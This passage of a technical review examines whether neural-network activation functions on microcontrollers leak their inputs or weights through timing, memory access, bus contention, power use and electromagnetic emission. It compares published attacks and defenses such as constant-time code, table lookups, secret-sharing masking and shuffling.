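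The Padé formula for tanh also contains a division, but a floating-point one. For the Cortex-M4's floating-point hardware, Arm's manual gives a single figure of 14 cycles for both division and square root. The measurements are consistent with a fixed duration, since the sigmoid in the 88-cycle test divided a different pair of numbers for almost every one of its 1,601 inputs and the total cycle count never changed. None of the protected functions needs a square root at run time, because the one in the GELU formula is a constant.

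In Arm's table, a conditional branch takes one cycle if the processor does not jump. If the processor jumps, the branch takes one cycle plus the time to refill the pipeline, the queue of instructions in preparation. Mbed's *Cortex-M3 Instruction Set Summary* puts the refill at one to three cycles on that closely related core, depending partly on how the target instruction is aligned in memory. Nakai and colleagues reported one or three cycles for ReLU, which would fit a refill of two cycles.

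Chips without floating-point hardware are a much bigger problem. On the ATmega328P or the Cortex-M0+, every floating-point operation calls a library routine, and these routines usually contain branches. The Padé formula would call them about 14 times per input. Even a branch-free activation function could therefore take different times for different inputs, unless the programmer also replaced the arithmetic, as Maji and colleagues did for multiplication.

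The same can happen by accident on the Cortex-M4, whose hardware handles only 32-bit floating-point numbers. In C and C++, 0.5 is a 64-bit constant and 0.5f a 32-bit one. Leaving out the f can make part of the calculation run in 64 bits, and therefore in software.

### Flash memory and unusual numbers

At high clock speeds, the processor is faster than flash memory and spends extra cycles, called wait states, waiting for instructions. Mbed's cycle counts are based on zero wait states, so adding up the figures in such a table may not give the real running time. The 2026 code ran from flash, and Tyvodar and colleagues say that wait states and fetching instructions in advance could have had a minor influence.

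For a single function, the waits should be the same for every input, because the processor fetches the same instructions from the same addresses. Two different functions that take the same time are less certain to stay equal, because a change elsewhere in the program may move them to other addresses, and one that took 108 cycles might then take 109.

Very small numbers could also make the running time vary. The 32-bit format stores numbers below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ in a form called subnormal, which has fewer significant digits. Some desktop processors take many times longer to calculate with subnormal numbers. The Cortex-M4's cycle table lists no extra cycles for them, but the published timing tests don't cover this case, because their smallest nonzero input is 0.01.

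A normal input can also cause the problem if a calculation turns it into a subnormal number. If a program computes x⁶ directly, an input of 10⁻⁷ gives 10⁻⁴², which is subnormal. A neuron's weighted sum will rarely be that close to zero without being exactly zero, so any leak would probably be small.

The 2026 method excludes infinities and NaN, but they can still occur. An infinity can arise when a sum exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN. A working network should produce neither, but a faulty sensor or an attacker who controls the input might cause either.

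Infinities and NaN can affect both the result and the timing. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a masked function's output for a NaN input depends on how the programmer wrote the comparisons. Software floating-point routines often handle these values through early exits, which would change the running time. The Cortex-M4's hardware may treat them like any other number, but the 2026 tests didn't include them.

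### How to check the timing

Reading the machine code, as Tyvodar and colleagues did, can rule out secret-dependent branches for all inputs, including those nobody has timed. But it doesn't show how long the instructions take, and the conclusion applies only to the build examined. A new compiler version or a changed setting requires another reading.

Cycle counts include the effects of the processor and the memory, but only for the inputs tested. A 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values. At 108 cycles per call and 84 MHz, running one activation function on all of them would take about an hour and a half, plus the time to record the results. Exhaustive testing is therefore realistic for a single function, but it would be impossible for a whole layer with hundreds of inputs.

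If the measurements are noisy, a statistical test can check for a timing difference between groups of inputs. The tool dudect applies Welch's t-test, the same kind of test that Breier and colleagues used on their random delays. It needs no knowledge of the program and works on the real device. According to Schneider and colleagues, an attacker can usually exploit the leaks such tools find, but the tools miss many others. The t-test adds nothing for code that takes exactly 88 cycles on every call, since there is no variation to analyze.

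Other tools run the program with different secrets and compare the instructions and addresses, as Schneider and colleagues did. *DALC-CT* (2026) presents a recent one. These tools can identify the exact instruction where two runs diverge, which a t-test can't. But they compare only the runs they make, so they can find leaks but can't prove there are none. Schneider and colleagues made eight runs per experiment. They also left out instructions whose duration depends on their operands, so their study would not have flagged a variable-time division.

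Formal verification can cover all inputs. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues did this in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations* (2016) by reasoning about two runs of a program with the same public inputs but different secrets. If the two runs always take the same branches and use the same addresses, the branches and addresses can't reveal the secret. Their tool analyzes LLVM's intermediate code after optimization, so it accounts for the simplification stage but not the last stage, where LLVM can still turn a selection into a branch.

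*Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* gives computer-checked proofs of constant time that extend down to RISC-V machine code. The proofs rely on a list of what each instruction may reveal. Division, for example, counts as revealing its operands, so a program that divides a secret number fails the check.

*FreeSBee* (2026) describes a compiler pipeline for constant-time code and checks the result in two ways. A timing analyzer calculates the shortest and longest possible running times of the finished machine code. If they are equal, the program is constant-time under the analyzer's model of the processor. A t-test on real measurements then checks for any remaining variation that depends on the secret.

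Calculations of this kind are accurate only if the cycle count for each instruction is correct, and even manufacturers sometimes publish wrong counts. In 2010, Arm corrected its Cortex-M4 table, which had listed two cycles for an integer multiplication that takes one.

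## What can memory access still reveal?

A program can avoid every branch, take the same number of cycles for every input, and still leak information through the memory addresses it reads. The clearest example is a lookup table, which stores an activation function's values so the program doesn't have to calculate them.

### A table position that gives away the input

Many networks on microcontrollers store the values that pass between layers as 8-bit integers. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* defines such a format for the framework formerly called TensorFlow Lite. The integers run from −128 to 127, and each stands for a real number:

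real value = (integer − zero point) × scale

With a zero point of 0 and a scale of 1/16, for example, the integer 16 stands for 1.

Because there are only 256 possible inputs, a program can compute all their sigmoid values in advance. For an input of 16, it reads the entry for 16, which contains 0.731 in 8-bit form. The lookup needs no branch or exponential, and it takes the same time for every input if the chip reads every entry equally fast.

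The address of the entry, however, depends directly on the input. Anyone who sees the address learns the neuron's weighted sum to its full 8-bit precision, while a branch in ReLU reveals only the sign. Many observers see only which block of memory the program used, so they learn less. Caches hold copies of recently used memory in blocks called lines, often 64 bytes long, and operating systems manage memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. For a table of 256 one-byte entries that starts at the beginning of a block, the leak is as follows:

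| Smallest block the observer can distinguish | Table entries in it | Bits of the input revealed |
|---|---|---|
| One byte | 1 | 8 |
| A 64-byte cache line | 64 | 2 |
| A 4,096-byte page | all 256 | 0 |

### Which libraries use tables?

CMSIS-NN is Arm's library of neural-network functions for Cortex-M chips. The *Activation Functions* documentation for version 3.1.0 describes an 8-bit function for sigmoid and tanh that uses "direct table look-up". Each of the two tables has 256 entries, according to a file listing from Keil, which publishes development tools for Arm chips. The current edition of the documentation lists sigmoid and tanh only for 16-bit values, again with a table, and its 8-bit functions are all variants of ReLU.

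Tables for 16-bit values usually have far fewer entries than there are possible inputs. In ML Platform's specification of standard neural-network operations, the example table for sigmoid has 513 entries and covers inputs from −16 to 16 in steps of 1/16. If the 65,536 possible inputs cover the same range, each step contains 128 of them, so the position read in the table reveals about nine of the input's 16 bits.

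The full version of TensorFlow Lite, meant for larger devices such as phones, also has 256-entry tables for 8-bit sigmoid and tanh. In an undated copy of the TensorFlow source code, two of the three versions of each function fill a table while preparing the network, then look up each value in it. On 64-bit Arm processors, the program can load the whole table into registers and look up 16 values at a time there, so the memory addresses don't depend on those values. If the number of values isn't a multiple of 16, the program looks up the remaining ones in memory as usual.

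Google also wrote an 8-bit sigmoid that doesn't use a table, for TensorFlow Lite Micro, the framework's microcontroller version. *Vectorized Logistic for int8* (2024) contains the code, written for Google's Kelvin processor core, which handles up to 32 values at once. The code uses fixed-point arithmetic throughout and selects between results without branching. A designer therefore has to check the library, version and processor to find out whether an activation function uses a table.

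### Evidence from a server processor

The most detailed study of memory access in activation functions concerns servers. Spielman and colleagues ran TensorFlow Lite Micro in an Intel SGX enclave. In their threat model, a hostile operating system can interrupt the program after every instruction and see which memory pages it uses. This let them count the instructions in each function call and work out which path the program had taken.

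The exponential function in Intel's SGX library had 11 such paths. For example, an input so large that the result overflowed took 17 instructions, and one so negative that the result underflowed took 18. The boundaries between paths lie at known inputs, so observing which path ran narrows the possible values of a neuron's weighted sum.

Their main test used a network that predicts insurance costs from 11 inputs. Its first layer had 100 neurons, with 1,200 weights and biases in total, and used eˣ itself as the activation function, which is unusual. They recovered all of that layer's parameters by choosing the network's inputs and combining the observations. The average error fell below 1% after about 20 runs per parameter, or about 24,000 in total, plus a calibration phase.

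Some errors were well above that average. After 20 runs per parameter, the worst estimate was off by about 450%, and after 55 runs it was off by about 15%. The researchers suspect rounding problems in neurons with very small weights.

They also recovered the first layer of a smaller network with four sigmoid neurons, this time using the branches that the framework adds to sigmoid. For the second layer, they obtained many constraints but not the signs they needed to solve for the weights. Deeper layers are harder because a sigmoid's output is always between 0 and 1, so an attacker may be unable to push the next layer's sums across the boundaries between paths.

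Spielman and colleagues then checked whether the activation functions in common frameworks had memory access patterns that depended on the input. Their survey included softmax, which turns a layer's outputs into probabilities:

| Framework and C library | ReLU | Exponential | Sigmoid | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Lite Micro, SGX library, no optimization | leaks | leaks | leaks | leaks |
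| TensorFlow Lite Micro, SGX library, optimized for size | safe | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite Micro, glibc, optimized for size | safe | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| TensorFlow Lite, glibc | safe | leaks | safe | safe |
| TensorFlow on a CPU, glibc | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| PyTorch, glibc | safe | not applicable | leaks | safe with vector instructions |

The "safe" entries don't cover instructions whose running time depends on their operands. The entry for TensorFlow's exponential is also doubtful. In the study's text, the researchers say that this function calls glibc, the usual C library on Linux, and they describe glibc's exponential as highly dependent on the input.

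The larger frameworks mostly did better because they use fast mathematics libraries such as Eigen and sleef. PyTorch used sleef for softmax but the standard library's exponential for sigmoid. Even its softmax was safe only if the program detected the right vector instructions, and in an enclave a hostile operating system can falsify that check.

### What carries over to a microcontroller?

The attack itself doesn't work on a typical microcontroller. Barbosa, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *BUSted Second Stop!*, note that microcontrollers don't support virtual memory, so an attacker has no page system to watch. Many devices also run only the manufacturer's program. If a network takes 8-bit inputs, an attacker can't feed it the very large numbers that made the server attack fast.

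The vulnerable code carries over to microcontrollers, since TensorFlow Lite Micro was written for them. An attacker who can time individual calls may be able to tell some of the same paths apart, although running time is less exact than an instruction count. The study provides little evidence about small lookup tables, because a 256-byte table usually fits within one page, and someone who sees only which pages are accessed can't tell which entry the program read.

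Cache attacks also have fewer targets. According to *SoK* (2024), a survey of Cortex-M security, most Cortex-M chips have neither a cache nor a branch predictor. Without a cache, reading one table entry from RAM should take as long as reading another.

Flash memory is less predictable because some chips read it in blocks and keep recent blocks in a small buffer. On such a chip, an entry already in the buffer arrives sooner than one that isn't, so lookup time can depend on the current input and on earlier ones. This can affect constant tables like those in the older CMSIS-NN, because compilers for microcontrollers normally put such tables in flash. TensorFlow Lite builds its tables while the program runs, so they are in RAM.

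### Contention on a shared bus

Researchers have shown that even simple microcontrollers can reveal when a program accesses memory. The processor shares its connection to memory, the bus, with other components, usually including a direct memory access (DMA) controller, which copies data without involving the processor. If both try to access the same memory in the same cycle, one has to wait, and the delay reveals that the other was using the memory at that moment.

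*BUSted!!! Microarchitectural Side-Channel Attacks on the MCU Bus Interconnect* (Rodrigues, Oliveira and Pinto, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this delay. The attacker's program runs on the same chip as the victim's but cannot access the victim's data. It sets up the DMA controller and timers in advance, which record the delays while the victim's program occupies the processor. The researchers used the attack against a smart lock on two Cortex-M chips with TrustZone, Arm's hardware separation between secure and ordinary programs.

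Equal total running time doesn't prevent this attack. *Hand Me Your SECRET, MCU!* (Rodrigues and Pinto, 2023), a presentation of the work, shows two paths through the lock's keypad code, one for a pressed key and one for an unpressed key. Both take 17 cycles but access memory at different points, so the delays reveal which path ran. A ReLU whose two branches take the same time could leak the sign of its input in the same way.

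Masked activation functions should hide their inputs better, because each accesses memory at the same moments for every input. Contention reveals when a program reads a memory but not which address it reads, so two table entries in the same memory should look alike. Different functions might still be distinguishable, because even with equal cycle counts they may access memory at different times. Tyvodar and colleagues measured only total cycle counts, so their results can't show whether the access times differ.

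None of these studies attacked a neural network, and long programs are difficult targets. The original method observes one cycle per run, so a program with twice as many cycles needs twice as many runs, each twice as long. Barbosa and colleagues measured or estimated how long a complete recording would take on a Cortex-M4 at 168 MHz:

| Program | Cycles | Time for one complete recording |
|---|---|---|
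| Smart lock | 2,637 | 39 milliseconds |
| AES encryption | 41,476 | 16 seconds |
| RSA encryption | 81.9 million | 432 days (estimate) |

A single activation function is shorter than any of these, but Nakai and colleagues' whole network takes about 24 million cycles. Barbosa and colleagues developed a faster method that observes many cycles per run. Its recordings differed for different AES inputs, but the researchers did not recover a key.

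The attacker also has to get a program onto the chip. STMicroelectronics' *Security bulletin TN1474-ST-PSIRT* (2023) describes the attack as complex because the attacker must know the secure code and have the right to run a malicious program beside it. According to the bulletin, only applications with secret-dependent control flow or memory access are vulnerable, and the company claims no protection against such attacks. The news site Computing reported that Arm likewise denied that its architecture had failed.

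Chip designers can remove the contention itself. In *MCU-Wide Timing Side Channels and Their Detection*, Müller, Duque Antón and colleagues (2023) checked the design of Pulpissimo, a RISC-V microcontroller. They compared two copies of the design that differed only in the victim's protected memory accesses. If a difference could spread to anything the attacker could later read, the design was vulnerable. They found a new version of the attack that needs no timer, changed the hardware, and proved the new design secure against this class of leak. *Beyond Cache Attacks*, a study of chips with several processors, proposes giving each component fixed time slots on the bus, so that one component's traffic can't delay another's. A component may then have to wait for its slot even when the bus is free.

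### Reading the whole table or replacing it

A program can hide which table entry it needs by reading every entry and using masks to keep only that one, as OpenSSL does. For an 8-bit activation function, this means reading 256 entries instead of one. If each entry takes five one-cycle instructions to read, compare, mask and combine, a lookup takes about 1,280 cycles, roughly 12 times as long as the protected functions of Tyvodar and colleagues. At the same rate, the smaller table of 32 entries in musl's exponential function would take 160 cycles, plus the rest of the calculation.

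TensorFlow's method for 64-bit Arm processors takes much less work because it loads the table once and reuses it for many values. But the table fills 16 registers of 128 bits each, far more than a Cortex-M4's general registers can hold.

The alternative is to replace the table with arithmetic, such as the Padé formula. The formula takes 88 or 108 cycles, which is slower than an unprotected lookup, at a few cycles, but much faster than reading all 256 entries. The Padé code needs floating-point hardware to run at that speed. Google's 8-bit sigmoid avoids floating point by using integer multiplications, additions and shifts, and it replaces division with a starting estimate and three rounds of correction. Google wrote it for a processor with vector instructions, so its speed there doesn't indicate how fast the same arithmetic would run on a Cortex-M4.

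### Skipped zeros and early exits

Other parts of a network can leak the information that a protected activation function hides. ReLU turns every negative sum into zero, and some programs save time by skipping multiplications by zero in the next layer. If 120 of a neuron's 200 inputs are zero, such a program does 80 multiplications instead of 200. The running time then reveals how many neurons in the previous layer had positive sums, even if a masked ReLU computed their outputs. If the program also reads only the weights for nonzero inputs, the memory addresses it accesses reveal which neurons had positive sums.

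Early exits can cause much larger differences. In *BranchyNet*, Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017) add extra classifiers partway through a network. If one is confident enough, the network returns its answer and skips the remaining layers. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Efficient Inference* (2017) uses a similar design, in which the prediction time for each example depends on the exit decision.

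Both papers are about saving time and don't examine security, but an observer who times a whole run could probably tell which exit the network took. That would reveal how easy the input was to classify and, if some classes are easier than others, something about the answer. A program could hide the exit by always running every layer and selecting the answer with masks, but it would lose all the time that early exits save.

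## What can power use and electromagnetic emission still reveal?

Two runs of a program can take the same number of cycles and still draw different amounts of power. A chip's power use depends on the numbers it handles as well as the instructions it runs, because changing a bit from 0 to 1 or back takes energy. The current also creates an electromagnetic field, which a small probe near the chip can pick up.

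Engineers often estimate power use from the Hamming weight, the number of bits set to 1 in a word. Erata, Piskac and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Towards Automated Detection of Single-Trace Side-Channel Vulnerabilities in Constant-Time Cryptographic Code* that average power rises with the Hamming weight on several microcontrollers, including Cortex-M4 chips.

The Hamming weight of most words reveals little about their value. About 600 million 32-bit words contain exactly 16 ones. But a bit mask is either all zeros or all ones, so its Hamming weight is either 0 or 32, and even a rough estimate is enough to tell which.

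### The masked ReLU

The masked ReLU of Maji and colleagues turns the input's sign bit into such a mask. For the inputs 123 and −123, the 8-bit words in the calculation contain the following numbers of ones:

| Step | Input +123 | Input −123 |
|---|---|---|
| pa | 6 | 3 |
| pa >> 7 | 0 | 8 |
| NOT(pa >> 7) | 8 | 0 |
| AND pa | 6 | 0 |

Maji and colleagues recorded the power use of this ReLU for random positive inputs and random negative inputs, then compared the two groups with a t-test. With more than 25 measurements, |t| exceeded 4.5, so the code's power use depends on the input's sign even though it takes the same time for every input.

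A t-test compares averages, so this result doesn't show how often an observer could read the sign from a single recording. An experiment by Erata and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They wrote a constant-time function that adds a number x to a running total only if x is at least 64. It computes NOT((x − 64) >> 7) AND x and adds the result, so it is almost the same calculation as the masked ReLU. They compiled the code at -O3 and ran it on a Cortex-M4. The difference between the two masks was visible in a single recording, which they compared with a reference made from 100 recordings of each kind.

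However, each recording covered eight calls, and all eight values were on the same side of the threshold, so the same mask appeared eight times. In a neural network, each neuron's ReLU runs once per input, and neighboring neurons often have different signs. Reading one sign from one recording of a network is therefore probably harder than it was in this experiment.

Erata and colleagues also built a tool, Pascal, that searches a compiled program for instructions whose possible results differ most in Hamming weight. It found all 30 of the published weaknesses in constant-time cryptographic code that they tested it on. In the conditional addition, the instruction that leaked depended on the compiler settings, so a programmer can't reliably locate such a leak by reading the source code.

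Replacing the mask with a conditional move would not solve the problem, because ReLU still outputs zero for every negative input. The program stores that zero, and the next layer loads it. *Exploiting Load/Store Leakage of Sparse Vectors for Key Recovery in HQC* (2026) describes how this kind of leakage can be used to attack an encryption scheme. The attack assumes that an observer can tell an all-zero word from any other word, but not that the observer can estimate Hamming weights more precisely.

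Tyvodar and colleagues' saturation steps may have a similar weakness. They use 32-bit masks whose values depend on whether the input lies beyond a threshold. Power recordings could therefore reveal whether a sigmoid, tanh, GELU or Swish has saturated, and on which side. Nobody seems to have published power measurements of these functions, so we don't know how visible the masks are in practice.

One sign per neuron can be valuable to an attacker. Grover and colleagues identified most handwritten digits from such signs alone, but their record was complete and error-free, whereas signs read from power recordings would contain mistakes.

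### Weights in constant-time multiplications

Maji and colleagues found that their constant-time multiplication also leaked through power use. They tested it with correlation power analysis, a standard statistical method that compares measured power with predictions. For each possible weight, the analyst predicts how many ones the binary product would contain for each of several known inputs. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, for example, a weight of 5 gives products with 2, 2 and 4 ones, while a weight of 7 gives products with 3 ones each time. The weight whose predictions follow the measurements most closely is probably correct.

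On the ATmega328P, with inputs from 0 to 255, the method revealed the weight's sign through the product's highest byte and its magnitude through the lowest byte. The bits of the highest byte are mostly ones for small negative numbers and mostly zeros for small positive numbers.

Batina and colleagues recovered weights from ordinary code by measuring electromagnetic emission. Making the multiplication constant-time removes the timing leak but not the electromagnetic one, because the processor still has to handle the product.

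### Recognizing functions from their emissions

Power use and emission also depend on which instructions run, so they may reveal which activation function a network uses. Takatoi and colleagues tested this on an Arduino Uno. They opened the package of its ATmega328P, held a probe above the bare chip, and recorded the emission while the first neuron of a small network ran with sigmoid, tanh, ReLU or softmax. They averaged 400 runs for each function on the oscilloscope, then smoothed the result to bring out its peaks.

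Takatoi and colleagues could tell all four activation functions apart. ReLU was by far the fastest and softmax, at 696 microseconds, by far the slowest. Sigmoid and tanh took almost equally long, but tanh's recording had two additional peaks, which the researchers attributed to an extra multiplication and subtraction. The attacker doesn't need to know the input. The researchers describe the method as needing only one or a few measurements, although they averaged each of theirs over 400 runs.

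They expected the method to work against constant-time code too, since idle instructions can equalize the running times but can't disguise the operations. They left testing this to future work. Their results only partly support the idea, because running time was enough to identify two of the four functions, and equalizing the times would remove that clue. The comparison of sigmoid with tanh is better evidence, because it relied mostly on the shape of the recording.

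The 2026 design gives an observer less to recognize than idle instructions would, because all five functions run arithmetic from the same tanh approximation. They still differ in a few operations. For example, GELU computes x³ first, and Swish ends with an extra multiplication.

Takatoi and colleagues distinguished sigmoid from tanh by a difference of about this size, but on a much slower chip, the ATmega328P. A floating-point multiplication takes about 148 cycles on that chip but only about one on the Cortex-M4, so an extra multiplication takes up far less of a recording from the Cortex-M4. It is an open question whether an attacker could still find it. Tyvodar and colleagues acknowledge that power use and emission "were not studied in the same depth" as timing, and report only timing measurements.

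### Splitting values into random shares

To protect against power analysis, a program has to break the link between its secrets and the numbers the processor handles, which is the purpose of secret-sharing masking.

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) presents the first hardware design of this kind for neural networks. The design runs on a reconfigurable chip, not a microcontroller, and recognizes handwritten digits with a binarized network, in which all weights and hidden-neuron outputs are 1 or −1. The activation function is then the sign of the weighted sum.

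The sums are easy to protect. The design splits a pixel value a into a random number r and the difference a − r, so that 200 might become 150 and 50. It sums the random numbers and the differences separately, and the two totals add up to the original sum. The activation function is harder to protect because it needs the sign of the original sum, and adding the two totals would expose that sum. The design instead works out the carries of the addition one bit at a time in a chain of 19 small lookup tables, and hides each intermediate result with a fresh random bit.

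Even subtracting a random number r from a pixel a can leak information about the pixel through the sign of the result. If both range from 0 to 255, the difference is positive about 75% of the time for pixels above 128 and 25% of the time for those below. Cryptographic programs avoid this by letting numbers wrap around, which removes the sign, but this network needs ordinary sums. Dubey and colleagues therefore computed the sign bit in circuits that use nearly the same power for 0 and 1. After 40,000 recordings, a statistical test could still detect a difference.

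Power analysis succeeded after 200 recordings with the random numbers switched off. With them on, an analysis that looks at one intermediate value at a time failed even with 100,000 recordings, but one designed to detect the combined effect of both shares succeeded after about 3,700. Dubey and colleagues include this second attack to show that 100,000 recordings were enough for a fair test of the first. The 3,700 figure matters more to someone relying on the defense, although it comes from a low-noise laboratory board and a real device would probably require more.

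Protection increased the time per image by a factor of 2.3, from 3,192 to 7,248 cycles, and the number of lookup tables on the chip by a factor of 2.7. The abstract gives factors of 2.8 for time and 2.3 for area, almost the reverse. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) reports that a later version, which masked the entire network, took 3.5 times as long and used 5.9 times the area. A third version used arithmetic that wraps around and was more efficient, but other researchers broke it through power leakage caused by heat.

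*ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduced the overhead of masking in software. It focused on the activation function and the final step that picks the class with the highest score, because both depend on extracting a sign bit, which takes a lot of computation on shares. *ARMOR* extracts the bit with lookup tables. An ordinary lookup would leak the position being read through the memory address, but if a random value hides that position, the address by itself reveals nothing. This method performed 42% better than the best earlier software masking for binarized networks.

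Shin and colleagues also removed faulty building blocks that had reduced the accuracy of earlier masked networks. The example output published with *ARMOR*'s code shows no losses in the hidden or output layers across 10,000 digit images. The network misclassified 1,097 of the images, apparently because it is a small binarized network and not because of masking. The code measures clock cycles on a PC processor, so the 42% may not carry over to a microcontroller.

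Neither design covers sigmoid, tanh, GELU or Swish. The tanh approximation multiplies and divides floating-point numbers that depend on the input, and splitting those operations into shares would be much harder than splitting a sum.

Shares can also recombine by accident inside the processor. For example, the shares 10110010 and 11001001 together hide the secret 01111011. If the second share overwrites the first in a register, the bits that change are those set to 1 in the secret, so the power use depends on the secret's Hamming weight even though the program never combined the shares. Zeitschner and Moradi (2026), in *CoMEMS*, point out that manufacturers keep such processor details confidential, so programmers may not know which design choices undermine their masking. Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede (2026), in *Masking Out of Order*, found leaks of this general kind in power measurements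 of processors that reorder instructions to save time.

### Shuffling the order of the work

Shuffling adds less overhead. The program performs a neuron's multiplications in a new random order for each input, so an attacker can't tell which part of a recording belongs to which weight. The sum stays the same apart from small rounding differences.

Software usually creates the random order with the Fisher–Yates algorithm, which repeatedly swaps an entry of a list with a randomly chosen one. The algorithm uses a division to turn a large random number into a position in the list. Earlier researchers had shown that the power use of this division reveals the position, so an attacker could put the recordings back in order. Puškáč and colleagues masked the position with secret random factors and replaced the division with additions, subtractions and comparisons.

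The shuffled version was tested on a Cortex-M4 with a network of 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons. Having so few inputs favors the attacker, because shuffling can move each multiplication to only a few positions. A few hundred recordings were enough to recover a weight from the unprotected version, but with shuffling the analysis failed to find the weight's exponent and digits even with 50,000 recordings.

The analysis still gave the correct sign. Puškáč and colleagues suspect this happened because most of the numbers in the test were positive, which would favor a positive sign whatever the weight was. The two weights they report in detail, 1.43 and 0.99, are both positive, so we can't tell from this test whether shuffling exposes the sign.

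The protected network took 4% to 10% longer than an unprotected one and had to store two lists of secret numbers, each about as long as the largest layer. This overhead is far lower than that of secret-sharing masking, but the protection is weaker in principle because shuffling, like random delays, makes the informative signal harder to find without removing it. Enough measurements can overcome shuffling, though Puškáč and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take about 47 million for a small network that shuffles both its neurons and the multiplications within each neuron.

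Their own method leaves the activation functions unchanged. The recordings still showed how many neurons each layer had, and the activation functions were easy to distinguish from the multiplications. If a neuron uses a masked ReLU, its two masks look as different as before.

Other researchers have moved the shuffling into the processor. In *PermuteV*, Narkthong, Jariyavajee and Xu (2025) designed a RISC-V core that runs the repetitions of a loop in random order, and they describe the added area and running time as minimal. *ShuffleV* (2025) presents a core that randomizes the order of individual instructions in any program without changing the software. Its tests included a network running on TensorFlow Lite Micro. Both approaches require a new chip, so they can't protect devices already in use.

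### Why these defenses still need constant-time code

Random shares and shuffling hide the numbers a program processes, but a branch that depends on a secret would still change the running time. Dubey and colleagues assumed that their hardware ran in constant time. Shuffling a neuron's multiplications doesn't change how long its ReLU takes.

Branches can also directly defeat a defense against power analysis. In *Double Strike* (2026), Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues studied MACPruning, a 2025 defense that randomly skips some multiplications in a network's first layer. It skips only inputs that matter little to the network's accuracy and uses branches to decide which ones. The original code wasn't available, so they wrote their own version for a Cortex-M4.

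Each path through the branches in that version left a recognizable pattern in the power recordings. The researchers used the patterns to identify the multiplications that the program never skips, and then analyzed only those. With up to 50,000 recordings, ordinary analysis had recovered 3 of the 25 important weights they targeted, and sorting by pattern raised that to 24.

Casalino and colleagues argue that removing the branches would not fix the defense. In the branch-free version they describe, the program calculates the address of one of two functions, one that multiplies and one that does nothing, and calls it. The two functions contain different instructions, so an observer could still tell which one ran. After enough runs, the observer could identify the important inputs, because the program never skips them. They didn't test this version, but the argument is convincing because the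 secret still determines which instructions the processor runs.

The same argument applies to a framework that picks each layer's activation function while the program runs. Calculating the function's address avoids a conditional branch, but the processor then runs only the chosen function, and its instructions shape the power use and emissions. Running all five functions and using masks to keep one result would avoid this, but it would take about 540 cycles per neuron instead of 108, and the masks would again differ in every bit.

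Constant-time code may even make power analysis slightly easier, because recordings of a function that always takes 108 cycles line up without adjustment. Random delays protect poorly against repeated timing, but they could help here by disturbing that alignment, which was their original purpose. Tyvodar and colleagues describe their method as complementary to such delays, and Puškáč and colleagues suggest testing shuffling combined with delays or secret-sharing masking.
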